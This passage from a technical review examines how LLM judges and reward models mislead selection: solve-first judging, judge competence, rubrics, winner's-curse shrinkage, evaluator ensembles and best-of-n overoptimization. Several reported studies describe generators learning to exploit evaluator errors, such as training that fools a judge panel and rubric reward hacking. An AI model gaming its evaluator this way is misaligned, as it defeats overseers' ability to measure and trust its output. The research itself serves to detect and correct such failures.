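Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper judge, did better on the interval task, overrating only 4 of 96 programs under ordinary judging. Gozel also asked both judges to solve each task three times. Haiku solved the interval task all three times and Opus only once, while neither solved the duration task. Gozel concludes that developers can predict where solve-first judging is safe by checking whether the judge can solve the task. This check cost only pennies per judge.

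That test is useful, but three attempts are too few to estimate a judge's success rate reliably. In Gozel's set-up, the judge writes one solution before the search begins and uses it throughout. If Opus solves the interval task only a third of the time, it had a one in nine chance of writing a correct solution in both runs. The complete success on that task may therefore have been partly luck, and a wrong initial solution could have locked in the same error that ordinary judging rewarded.

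Gozel's study covers four small tasks, one generator and one family of judges, and the result for Haiku rests on a single run. Gozel's preset admission rule would have excluded all four tasks, mostly because their hidden tests were too coarse. Gozel discloses this and reports the tasks anyway. Gozel also discloses a commercial interest as the founder of a company that assesses automated evaluators. Others can check the scores using the published programs and hidden tests. The study is good evidence that solve-first judging can backfire, but it can't show how often.

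Other evidence on wrong reference answers is mixed. Krumdick and colleagues had five judges use their own answers as references. On questions a judge had answered wrongly, this reduced agreement with the human labels for all five when they compared two answers, though each drop was within the margin of error. When they graded one answer at a time, agreement rose slightly for four of the five. Deliberately wrong references were more clearly harmful, cutting agreement from 0.46 with no reference to 0.21 on questions GPT-4o could answer.

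A judge that relies on its own wrong answer also rejects right ones. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou and colleagues noticed that verifiers often worked out their own answer without being told to. On hard problems, 39% of the verdicts that wrongly rejected a right answer contained a mistake in the verifier's own solution.

Few developers probably use solve-first judging by default. Gozel examined 24 standard judge configurations from eight evaluation packages and found none that required it. Nine included instructions for the judge to work through the problem with the candidate answer already visible, much like the recomputing judge in Zhou's experiment.

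### What "weak" should mean

The earlier comparison of generators and evaluators did not show what makes an evaluator weak. These experiments suggest that an evaluator's strength depends on its competence at the particular task, and that model size is a poor predictor of that competence.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, make this precise for questions with k possible answers. Suppose a judge finds the right answer with probability c, independently of the candidate, and its wrong answers are spread evenly over the other k − 1 options. If it accepts only matching answers, it accepts a right candidate with probability c and a wrong one with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1). Counting ties as half, its pairwise accuracy is

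1/2 + [c − (1 − c)/(k − 1)]/2.

A judge's pairwise accuracy exceeds 50% only if c, the share of questions it can solve, is greater than 1/k, the success rate of a random guess among k options. With four options, a judge that solves 40% of the questions has a pairwise accuracy of 60%. If the judge and generator tend to make the same mistakes, the judge's pairwise accuracy is lower.

In Chen and colleagues' tests, the same judge could be useful on one task and useless on another. Claude Sonnet solved 57% of a set of factual questions and had a pairwise accuracy of 74% when comparing answers to the same question. On research mathematics questions with five options, it solved 27% and had a pairwise accuracy of 49%. In a small follow-up, a judge that had done no better than chance on mathematics chose which revised instructions a system kept. The system's final accuracy was 24%, compared with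 35% when it kept revisions at random. Each method was run only twice, so this result only suggests that a judge that isn't competent at the task can make outputs worse.

Developers can't simply rely on a benchmark score to tell whether a judge can solve the questions, because the score can depend on how unfinished answers are counted. Chen and colleagues measured Sonnet's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at 84% when they excluded questions on which it ran out of space before answering, and 63% when they counted those as failures.

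A judge's size can also be a poor guide to its reliability when it has to check many separate criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared candidate judges with the majority verdict of three leading models on medical answers. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters agreed with the majority on 62% of the criteria, while GPT-OSS-20B, with 20 billion, agreed on 90%.

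Solving ability is still only a proxy for judging ability. Qwen3-4B could solve nearly all of Zhou's mathematics questions but graded answers to them badly, so a judge must also use that ability when it grades. Checking can also be easier than solving. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a judge can spot a wrong unit without knowing the answer. In *Variation in Verification*, verifiers that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking them, but their accuracy leveled off at around 65% on hard mathematics problems.

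A judge's information can matter as much as its ability. In Krumdick and colleagues' tests of single answers, the small Qwen 2.5 7B had a kappa of 0.63 when given human-written reference answers, while GPT-4o had 0.52 when using its own answers as references. A judge is therefore weak if it can't tell right answers from wrong ones on a given task with the instructions, information and computation it will have. The most direct test is to have it grade a sample of labeled answers under those conditions.

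### Work with no single right answer

Solve-first judging needs answers that the judge can match against its own. An essay or a summary has many acceptable versions, and a good one may have little in common with the judge's.

Giving the judge a correct reference answer can do harm in such cases. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found that a reference helped on single-answer questions but not on news summaries. Showing the judge the original article made its complaints about a summary more accurate, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that improvement. The judge presumably treated some harmless differences from the reference as errors.

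When work is based on a source, the source is a better standard for judging it. On a set of claims that people had checked against documents, three judges scored 57% to 59% without the documents, where chance is 50%, and 78% to 80% with them. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but without the documents it scored lower than the cheapest judge did with them. However, a source can only show whether a text is faithful to it, and a faithful summary may still leave out what matters.

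Another substitute is a *rubric*, a list of criteria fixed before the judge sees any answers. Mahmoud and colleagues used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, with a judge deciding which criteria each answer met. Every 25 training steps, they measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the judge that all three leading models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

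A fixed rubric gives less protection than a fixed answer. Matching two numbers takes almost no judgment, but deciding whether an essay explains a risk adequately takes more, and a plausible answer can earn credit for a criterion it doesn't meet. Rubrics can also omit part of what makes an answer good. Even after training with the stronger judge, leading models chose the trained generator's answers over the original generator's when they used the rubric, but chose the original generator's when they didn't. The trained generator's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

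It is also unclear who should write the rubric. *RubricBench* (2026) found that judges did worse with rubrics they wrote themselves than with human-written ones, and that more computation didn't close the gap. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports that criteria based on the differences between the answers being compared work substantially better than criteria based on the prompt alone. But criteria written after reading the answers lack the independence from those answers that protects solve-first judging.

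Judges could instead commit to evidence before choosing an answer. In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, Singh (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 extract evidence from two answers and then choose between them using only that evidence. This reduced agreement with human preferences by 4 to 6 percentage points compared with extracting the evidence and choosing in a single step, probably because the extracts left out details that the judges needed. The extracts also came from the candidate answers, so committing to them wouldn't make the judge independent of those answers even if agreement didn't fall.

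Zhou also suggests tests that a computer can run. A program can check a word limit or whether a quotation appears in the source, and persuasive wording can't change the result. For most open-ended work, though, such tests cover only part of what makes an answer good, and a generator trained on them alone could neglect the rest.

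## Correcting the reported score of a winner

Since the winner's score is too high on average, developers can lower it before they report it. The method that Smith and Winkler propose, which *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes, has three steps:

1. Choose a *prior*, the distribution of true values that one would expect before seeing any scores.
2. Describe how accurate the scores are, and use Bayes' rule to calculate each option's expected true value given the scores (its *posterior mean*).
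3. Rank the options by posterior mean instead of by score.

In the Gaussian model, the posterior mean of a candidate with score U is

m + h²·(U − m),

where m is the average quality and h² is the reliability of the score. The correction shrinks each score toward the average, keeping only a fraction h² of the distance. In the earlier example with 16 candidates, m is 0 and h² is 0.5, so the winner's average score of 2.50 shrinks to 1.25, which is its average true quality. With the four summaries that were all worth 6, the reliability is zero and every score shrinks to 6.

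The formula can leave out the number of candidates, even though the overstatement grows with that number, because it subtracts more points from higher scores. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) explains more generally that the scores determine which option wins, so anyone who has already taken all the scores into account learns nothing more from being told the winner.

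This argument requires the right prior. A common approach is empirical Bayes, which estimates the prior from the data and often assumes that it is normal. Andrews and colleagues tested this in simulations based on estimates of how well children from different US neighborhoods do economically. The resulting intervals contained the true value 1% of the time in some cities and over 80% of the time in others, and they tended to contain it less often where true values were further from normal. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, 2026) reports that a newer method reduced bias more than existing ones in simulations and in tests at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong.

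### When some scores are more reliable than others

If all the scores are equally reliable, shrinking them doesn't change their order. The developer reports a lower value but chooses the same candidate. If reliability differs, the correction can change the winner. Suppose quality averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and the evaluator is less accurate on one candidate than on the other:

| Candidate | Score | Standard deviation of error | Reliability | Corrected score |
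|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 0.2 | 5.6 |
| B | 7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6.6 |

A has the higher score, but B is the better choice.

Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations*, study how badly a selection rule can do in this situation. In their model, each score has a normal error with a known standard deviation, which differs between options. One application is online advertising, where a learned model predicts how often people will click on an ad but has more data on some groups of people than on others. Choosing the highest posterior mean is optimal, but it requires knowing the distribution of true values. The paper proves that two simpler rules can be arbitrarily bad compared with the optimal one:

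- Choosing the highest score fails when a few options have very large errors. Suppose 990 of 1,000 candidates have exact scores and 10 have errors with a standard deviation of 100, while quality has a standard deviation of 1. One of the 10 wins 99.9% of the time, and its quality is barely above average. Ignoring those 10 would give a true gain of 3.24.
- Subtracting a fixed multiple of each option's error size also fails in some cases. A small multiple doesn't exclude the noisiest options, while a large one penalizes good options with only moderate noise.

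Azizzadenesheli and colleagues propose drawing a random percentage and keeping that share of the options, starting with those whose errors tend to be smallest. The rule then chooses the remaining option with the highest score. It requires knowing which errors tend to be larger, but not their exact sizes. If half the options have small enough errors, the rule guarantees only 1/80 of the expected value of the best option. It protects against the worst cases but may be far from the best rule for a particular system.

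Even when errors are equal in size, the option with the highest score isn't always the best choice. In an example from the paper, true values are −1 or +1 and errors are −10 or +10, all equally likely. An option that scores 9 must have a true value of −1, and one that scores −9 must have a true value of +1, so the option with the lower score is better. This can't happen when all the errors follow the same normal distribution.

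### A test on models that rewrite their instructions

Hu and Tang ran the most direct test of shrinkage on AI systems, in experiments where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. Each round produced four new versions, and the best one replaced the current instructions if it scored higher on the selection questions. Hu and Tang measured true quality on a separate set of 600 questions.

The Gaussian formula described earlier predicted how much of the winner's advantage was real, and its predictions were off by 0.064 on average. Using the measured distribution of true effects instead of a normal one reduced this error to 0.034.

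Those predictions relied on held-out scores that a developer might not have, so Hu and Tang also estimated reliability from the selection questions alone. Each score is the share of questions answered correctly, so they could use the individual right and wrong answers to estimate how much the scores vary by chance. Subtracting this variance from the total leaves an estimate of the variance in true quality. For example, if the scores have a variance of 100 and chance accounts for 75, the reliability is 0.25. With 16 questions, the corrected estimate of the winners' average advantage over the other versions was within 0.6 points of the held-out figure, compared with a difference of 5.0 points without the correction. Estimates from single runs were much less precise.

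Accepting only versions that seem better adds a second kind of selection. Suppose a new version is 5 points worse than the current one, and the error in comparing them has a standard deviation of 5 points. The system accepts the new version only when the error in its favor exceeds 5 points, and such errors average 7.6 points. So an accepted change appears, on average, to be a gain of 2.6 points when it is a loss of 5.

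Hu and Tang included this effect in their predictions and took the prior from a separate pilot study. The table gives the average overstatement of an accepted gain, in percentage points. "Later" means the current instructions had already won an earlier round on the same questions.

| Selection questions | First round, observed | First round, predicted | Later, observed | Later, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
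| 16 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 256 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

In the first round, the formula's predictions matched the observed overstatement well on average but were poor for some individual tasks. With 16 questions, the formula predicted an overstatement of 5.9 points on one task and 7.0 on another, but the observed values were 1.9 and 12.9. Each of these figures is based on only four to six accepted changes.

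### Why reusing a test set changes the formula

The formula assumes new selection questions in every round, but most systems reuse the same ones. Suppose the current instructions produce correct answers to 60% of all questions but, by luck, scored 75% on the 16 selection questions. A new version that produces correct answers to 65% of all questions, without the same luck, will score about 65% on those 16 questions and be rejected, because its true gain of 5 points appears as a loss of 10.

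Hu and Tang call this possible effect *lock-in*. It would explain why later changes were less overstated than the formula predicted, since a new version had to beat a score that was already too high. The experiments didn't establish that this was the cause. The earlier error also stays in the score, and later errors add to it, which fits the final scores mentioned earlier that were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions. Drawing new questions every round didn't improve the final result in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it.

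The same problem appeared in GEPA, a program that searches for better prompts. Hu and Tang started it from its own best earlier result and gave it 16 questions for choosing between prompts. The reported improvements were 25 points on each of two classification tasks, but the true improvements were 1.6 and 4.1 points. With 256 questions, the reported improvements were 3.0 and 3.7 points, and the true ones were 0.8 and 1.9.

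### Stricter rules for accepting changes

Shrinkage can also affect whether a system should replace its current instructions. If most new versions are harmful, a small measured gain is probably luck. With independent errors, a new version's expected true effect is positive only if its measured gain exceeds

average harm × (variance of error / variance of true effects).

In one pilot study, later rewrites lowered accuracy by 9.4 points on average, and their true effects had a standard deviation of 7.1 points. If the comparison error had the same standard deviation, the system should accept only rewrites with measured gains above 9.4 points.

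Hu and Tang compared three stricter rules with simply keeping whatever scored better, using 16 selection questions.

- A Bayesian rule based on the pilot data ended 2.1 points lower in held-out accuracy, with a 95% interval from 4.3 points lower to 0.1 points higher.
- Choosing a version on half the questions and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points lower, with a standard error of 1.2.
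- Requiring a statistically significant improvement ended 7.4 points lower for the smaller model on TREC and 12.3 points lower for the larger one.

Calibrated thresholds improved single decisions on new questions but not whole runs. One likely reason is that they also reject real improvements, which are hard to confirm with 16 questions. Lock-in may also make the simple rule cautious already. So a good estimate of how inflated a score is doesn't necessarily lead to a better system.

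### Checking the gain on unused questions

A more reliable correction is to test the starting and final instructions on questions that played no part in selection. Hu and Tang call this an audit. For runs with 16 selection questions, they compared it with two estimates that need no extra testing. The typical error is the root-mean-square difference between an estimate and the gain on other held-out questions.

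| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Average bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on the selection questions | 0 | +10.8 points | 15.5 points |
| Gain after shrinking | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| Audit with 16 questions | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Audit with 64 questions | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Audit with 128 questions | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Shrinking the winner's score removed most of the average bias but left errors of up to 8.5 points in individual settings. It can correct for differences in luck between new versions, but not for luck they all share on a reused set of questions. The 64-question audit removed the bias and used only a tenth of the resources needed to score the candidates during the run. However, its typical error was almost as large as the average true gain of 6.2 points, so it can't reliably detect a small improvement. Hu and Tang estimate that measuring gains of a few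 points would take a few hundred questions.

A small audit can be less accurate than the original score. In runs with 256 selection questions, the reported gain was 1.8 points too high on average, but its typical error was 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for a 64-question audit. The audit was unbiased but had much more random error.

An audit also stops protecting against inflated scores if developers use it for selection. If they audit ten finished systems on the same 64 questions and release the one that scores highest, its audit score will tend to overstate its performance too.

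### Confidence intervals for a winner

Andrews and colleagues correct the winner's estimate without a prior. They assume that each option's estimate is unbiased, with approximately normal error of known variance. Their *conditional* method accounts for the fact that the winner's estimate had to be higher than the runner-up's. It picks the true value at which, when the option wins against the same rivals, its estimate would be above the observed one half the time and below it half the time.

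The size of the correction depends on the winner's lead. The table applies their formula to independent estimates. Both columns are in standard errors of the winner's estimate.

| Lead over the runner-up | Amount to subtract |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.03 |
| 1.0 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.07 |
| 0.1 | 6.8 |

A clear winner needs almost no correction, but a near tie can produce an enormous correction and very wide confidence intervals. Andrews and colleagues therefore usually recommend a *hybrid* method, which limits the conditional interval to a range that is very likely to contain the winner's true value. In their study of neighborhoods, the average interval was 1.1 percentile points wide without correction, 3.6 with the hybrid method and 21.5 with the conditional one. The hybrid guarantee is weaker because it holds on average over all possible winners, not separately for each one.

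Their main example is a US job-training program tested at 13 sites. One site raised earnings by more than $6,500, but a replication at 12 other sites showed no benefit. In simulations, the estimate for the best site was too high about 85% of the time. Yet the correction changed the actual estimate by at most $3, because that site had a large lead. The winner's curse alone therefore can't explain why the replication failed.

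Another option is to choose with half the data and measure the winner with the other half. This removes the bias but makes the choice worse. In the job-training simulations, it lowered the average benefit of the chosen site by more than a quarter.

### Reporting the result of a benchmark search

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies data splitting to systems that search for better prompts. Its method, SIREN, starts after the search has produced a fixed shortlist. It repeatedly splits a set of questions that the search didn't use into two halves, using one half to set each prompt's weight and the other to measure the weighted accuracy. It then averages the results and calculates a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the weights and the measured accuracy.

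The guarantees apply only to the given shortlist, so they don't cover how much the result would vary if developers repeated the search. They also require weights that change smoothly with the scores. Always choosing the top prompt violates this condition, and in a simulation with near ties, intervals for that rule contained the true value only 89.8% of the time, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% for smooth weights.

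Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions with 11 models and two search methods. The highest score on the shortlist was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value on average, while SIREN was within 0.2 points. But this comparison favors SIREN, because the reference uses the same smooth weights as SIREN. At the setting they used, two prompts with accuracies of 40% and 30% get weights of about 52% and 48%. This puts the reference close to the shortlist's average, so the highest score exceeds it partly because the winning prompt really is better than average.

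Another of their baselines gives a better idea of the overstatement. They chose the top prompt on half the questions, measured it on the other half, and averaged the results over repeated splits. The highest score on the full set was only 0.7 to 0.9 points above this baseline, and part of that difference may exist because using all the questions leads to a better choice of prompt. A developer who plans to release the top prompt needs an estimate for the rule of picking the top prompt, not for a weighted mix of prompts.

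### Errors that new test data can't remove

In Hu and Tang's experiments, the error depended on which questions happened to be in the selection set, so it changed with new questions. A learned evaluator's fixed errors remain when the questions change. Suppose a judge overrates long answers by one point, and training has made a generator's answers longer but no better. Testing on 10,000 new prompts with the same judge would still show a one-point gain, and the larger sample would only make that false gain look more certain.

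A second evaluator helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first's. In the Gaussian model, if the two evaluators' errors have the same standard deviation and a correlation of ρ, the second evaluator overstates the winner by ρ times as much as the first does. For example, if the first evaluator overstates the winner of 16 candidates by 1.25 and the correlation is 0.6, the second overstates it by 0.75.

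Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found the same problem in systems that choose treatments or services for people. Researchers often train one model to make the choices and a second, on separate data, to predict how well those choices would work. This removes random errors that differ between the two datasets, but both models can still make the same mistakes if they share an oversimplified formula or if training pulls their predictions toward the average in the same way.

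Bastani and colleagues simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no method could do better than random assignment. The usual evaluation methods still showed employment gains of about 60%. They also found that corrections for the winner's curse, including the one from Andrews and colleagues, generally assume unbiased estimates. The average score on a random sample of test questions can be unbiased if the grading is correct, but a learned evaluator's score for a single output may not be.

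Bastani and colleagues recommend using actual outcomes when possible. If past assignments were random with known probabilities, researchers can look at people whose assignment matched the new method's choice and weight their outcomes to represent everyone. These estimates can be very noisy when the new choices differ greatly from past ones. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* accounts for this noise when choosing a method, giving up some expected benefit for a better chance of a significant result on held-out data. It also assumes known assignment probabilities.

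Developers of language models can often measure true quality more directly, by having people or reliable tests check a random sample of the selected outputs. They also need such checks to estimate the reliability used for shrinkage. Scoring the same answers twice would make a reward model seem perfectly reliable, because it would repeat the same errors. Instead, developers can have people grade several answers to each prompt and measure how much quality rises, on average, for each extra point of score. In the Gaussian model, this slope equals h². The graders' mistakes don't bias it if they are unrelated to the evaluator's score. But a slope measured on ordinary answers may be too high for the extreme ones that a large search selects, so the graded sample should include some of those winners.

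## Using several evaluators or a more cautious selection rule

If evaluators make different mistakes, averaging their scores before selecting an output cancels some of the error. Developers can also keep a single evaluator and rely less on its highest scores. Both approaches can change which output they select, whereas shrinking equally reliable scores changes only the score they report.

### How much error averaging removes

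Suppose J evaluators score the same candidates on the same scale. Each evaluator's error has variance σ², and any two evaluators' errors on the same candidate have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by J². There are J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances of ρσ², so

variance of the average error = σ²·[1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J].

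With five evaluators and a correlation of 0.5, the error variance is σ²(0.2 + 0.4), or 60% of a single evaluator's. As J grows, the first term approaches zero and the second approaches ρ, so adding evaluators can't reduce the variance below 50%. Five such evaluators reduce the error variance as much as 1.67 independent ones would, and adding more can't improve on two independent ones.

The table applies this to the earlier example with 16 candidates, in which quality and each evaluator's error have a standard deviation of 1.

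| Evaluators | Error variance | True gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 5, correlation 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 0.84 |
| Unlimited, correlation 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.44 | 0.72 |
| 5, independent errors | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.32 |

Five correlated evaluators cut the overstatement by a third but raise the true gain by only 12%.

A larger search can use up this improvement. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider average errors whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. Apart from any error that all the candidates share, best-of-n then overstates the winner by at most

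√(2v·ln n)

on average, and the shortfall is at most twice that. The errors may depend on quality. For a single evaluator with v = 1, the limit is 2.35 at 16 candidates. Averaging the five correlated evaluators lowers it to 1.82, but it is back at 2.35 with about 100 candidates.

The limit also holds when the search adapts to earlier scores, provided each new candidate's errors still average zero and have equally light tails. A generator trained against the evaluators can violate that condition by learning which outputs they overrate.

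### Why agreement is weak evidence

Suppose three judges score an answer whose true quality is 5. If their scores are 3, 5 and 7, they disagree, but their average is right. If all three give it an 8, they agree, and their average is 3 points too high.

Afrin and Shihab make this general by writing evaluator j's error as c + u_j, where c is an error that all the evaluators share and u_j is its own. If these parts are independent, then

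- variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J
- expected disagreement = Var(u)·(J − 1)/J

Disagreement here is the average squared distance between the scores and their mean. The shared error moves every score and the mean by the same amount, so it does not affect disagreement.

No analysis of the scores alone can recover the error that the evaluators share, because raising an answer's assumed true quality and lowering every evaluator's assumed error by the same amount leaves the scores unchanged. For example, an answer that receives 8 from all three evaluators may have a true quality of 8, or it may have a true quality of 5 and a shared error of 3. To tell these cases apart, developers need evidence from outside the panel or an assumption about how the errors arise.

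Researchers often use a stronger judge as that outside evidence, but its mistakes can distort the result. If this reference scores one answer two points too low, every evaluator appears to overrate that answer by two points. Afrin and Shihab prove that independent noise in the reference looks exactly like error shared by the evaluators. Using two references with independent errors solves this. Researchers measure the evaluators' errors against each reference, and the covariance between the two sets of measurements contains only the evaluators' real errors. But the measurement misses any mistakes that a reference shares with the evaluators.

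### Early experiments with ensembles

In 2023, two groups tested whether an *ensemble*, a set of reward models whose scores a system combines, could prevent overoptimization. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, followed the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, with a gold reward model standing in for people. They trained five small reward models that differed only in their random seed, and combined the scores in three ways:

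- the mean score
- the lowest score
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which penalizes disagreement

The researchers searched up to 12,500 candidates using reward models with 44 million parameters. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30%, and by up to about 75% when the researchers deliberately mislabeled a quarter of the training pairs. With those mislabeled pairs, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimization, but the two more conservative rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the conservative rules needed only a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered the final quality.

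This set-up favors ensembles because the mislabeled pairs were random. If people consistently overrate long answers, every reward model trained on their choices can learn the same preference.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less favorable conclusion, using human preference data for two of their three tasks. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, one for each combination of five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds. The models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 candidates, their choices differed more than half the time.

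Ensembles helped more when their reward models differed in pretraining than when they differed only in fine-tuning. On summaries of Reddit posts, outputs chosen by the largest single reward models beat the original generator's 85.3% of the time. An ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and one with different pretraining seeds to 90%. These win rates were measured with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so they may be too favorable. Pretraining several models also takes far more compute than fine-tuning copies of one.

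Even these ensembles failed when every member rewarded the same bad habit. Eisenstein and colleagues found five such habits after reinforcement learning:

- About half of a chatbot's answers became lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the preference data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The same summaries copied about twice as much text from the original posts.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter.
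- The news summaries also left out more numbers.

Using the lowest score causes another problem. Since the overall level of a reward model's scores for a prompt is arbitrary, one member of the ensemble may score every answer ten points lower than the other members do. The lowest score then always comes from that member, and the rest of the ensemble has no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by adding a term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

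### How much newer evaluators have in common

Afrin and Shihab tested panels of up to four reward models from three model families on 200 prompts. Two small generators wrote 32 candidates per prompt, and a reward model from a fourth family served as the reference. The panel of four was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent evaluators. Compared with one of its members, it lowered the overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other, on a standardized scale. The shortfall shrank less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. Noise in the reference may have made the panel members' errors look more similar than they were.

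Afrin and Shihab avoided that difficulty by using 120 GSM8K mathematics problems with known answers, on which they tried every combination of five reward models. With 32 candidates per problem, averaging all five models' scores selected a correct answer 10% of the time, although about 37% of the problems had one available. This was 2.8 percentage points better than the average single reward model, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. None of the more complicated ways of combining scores was clearly better than the mean. The generator was very weak, solving about 3% of problems per attempt, so the result may not apply to better generators.

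Shared error is harder to measure in open-ended work. Two reference models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so an estimate of shared error on those prompts would depend heavily on the choice of reference. Afrin and Shihab also derived a guarantee that developers could calculate from data, but 80 pairs of graded answers were far too few to make it informative. They estimate that it would take about 100,000 pairs.

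Larger panels of leading models have the same weakness. Afrin and Shihab cite a study by Guneet Kohli in which nine judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 in the formula above. Training can also exploit errors the judges share, as when Zhou's generator learned to fool a panel of judges from three model families.

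Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Simple agreement is misleading, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are independent. Their measure, CAPA, corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

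Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the models' probabilities for each option instead of only their top choices. Like Cohen's kappa, it is 0 for chance agreement and at most 1.

Nine judges graded 39 models' written answers to difficult questions without seeing reference answers. Each judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own. The correlation between a judge's scores and this similarity averaged 0.84 and remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%).

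Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even after correcting for accuracy. Replacing a panel's members with stronger models may therefore help less than expected. If each member's error variance falls from 1 to 0.5 but the correlation between their errors rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the error variance that averaging can't remove stays at 0.3.

### Fewer candidates and softer choices

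The simplest way to reduce optimization pressure is to use fewer candidates, which also saves computation. But in the Gaussian model, going from 1,000 candidates to 16 nearly halves the true gain. Using fewer candidates therefore improves outputs only if the larger search has gone past the point where true quality peaks.

*Soft best-of-n* chooses at random among all n candidates, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × score). If λ is 0, every candidate is equally likely to be chosen, and as λ grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. For scores of 6, 7 and 9, the probabilities are 14%, 23% and 63% when λ is 0.5, and 4%, 11% and 84% when λ is 1.

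In the Gaussian model, a softer selection rule lowers the true gain and the overstatement in the same proportion, so it has no advantage over picking the output with the top score and shrinking that score. Like a smaller n, a softer rule can improve outputs only if the very highest scores are misleading.

Khalaf and colleagues developed a method called HedgeTune for finding the right amount of pressure. It first replaces each score with its position u in the ranking, from 0 to 1. If q(u) is the average true quality at position u, the expected quality of the winner is the integral of q(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹. Quality peaks where the derivative with respect to n is zero:

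∫ q(u)·(1 + n·ln u)·uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

The factor 1 + n·ln u is positive only when u is above e^(−1/n), which is 0.94 when n is 16. Increasing n slightly from 16 therefore moves probability from outputs in the bottom 94% of scores to those in the top 6%. At the n where average quality peaks, this shift no longer changes average quality. For soft best-of-n, HedgeTune instead looks for the λ at which score and quality are uncorrelated on average within a set of candidates, with each candidate weighted by its chance of being selected.

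HedgeTune doesn't require the generator's probabilities, but it needs true-quality scores for a sample of outputs that the evaluator has also scored. Developers have to collect these only once, from people or from a stronger evaluator that is too expensive for everyday use. But the sample has to include enough high-scoring outputs. When the winner is chosen from 1,000 candidates, 95% of winners come from the top 0.3% of scores, and a random sample of 1,000 graded outputs would contain only about three in that range.

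In one test, Khalaf and colleagues used an evaluator that measured quality exactly except in its top 5% of scores, where higher scores meant lower quality. With a tuned λ, soft best-of-n achieved about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n, starting at about 50 candidates. In tests with trained reward models, the tuned method reached peak quality and avoided the decline that followed. When a reward model's scores always conflicted with quality, the best λ was 0, which means ignoring the reward model. These tests used a gold reward model to score 12,600 answers to each prompt, far more than people could grade. The equation can also have more than one solution, because quality can change direction more than once, so developers should look at the whole curve.

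Khalaf and colleagues also propose *best-of-Poisson*, which draws a random number of candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. If the scores are uniformly distributed, this method comes within 0.007 nats of the exact solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty at the same average score. It makes that solution easy to approximate without training, but it relies on the evaluator just as much.

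### Limiting how much selection can favor an output

*Pessimism* means judging an option by a cautious estimate of its value when the evidence about it is weak. A high score then counts for less if the output is unlike those the evaluator scores accurately. Huang and colleagues apply this principle by limiting how much selection can raise the probability of any output.

Their guarantees depend on *coverage*, which describes how likely the original generator is to produce the outputs of some better target generator. They measure it by dividing each output's probability under the target by its probability under the original, then averaging this ratio over the target's outputs. A larger average, C, means worse coverage. If the target produces only the best 1% of the original's outputs, in their original proportions, every ratio is 100, so C is 100.

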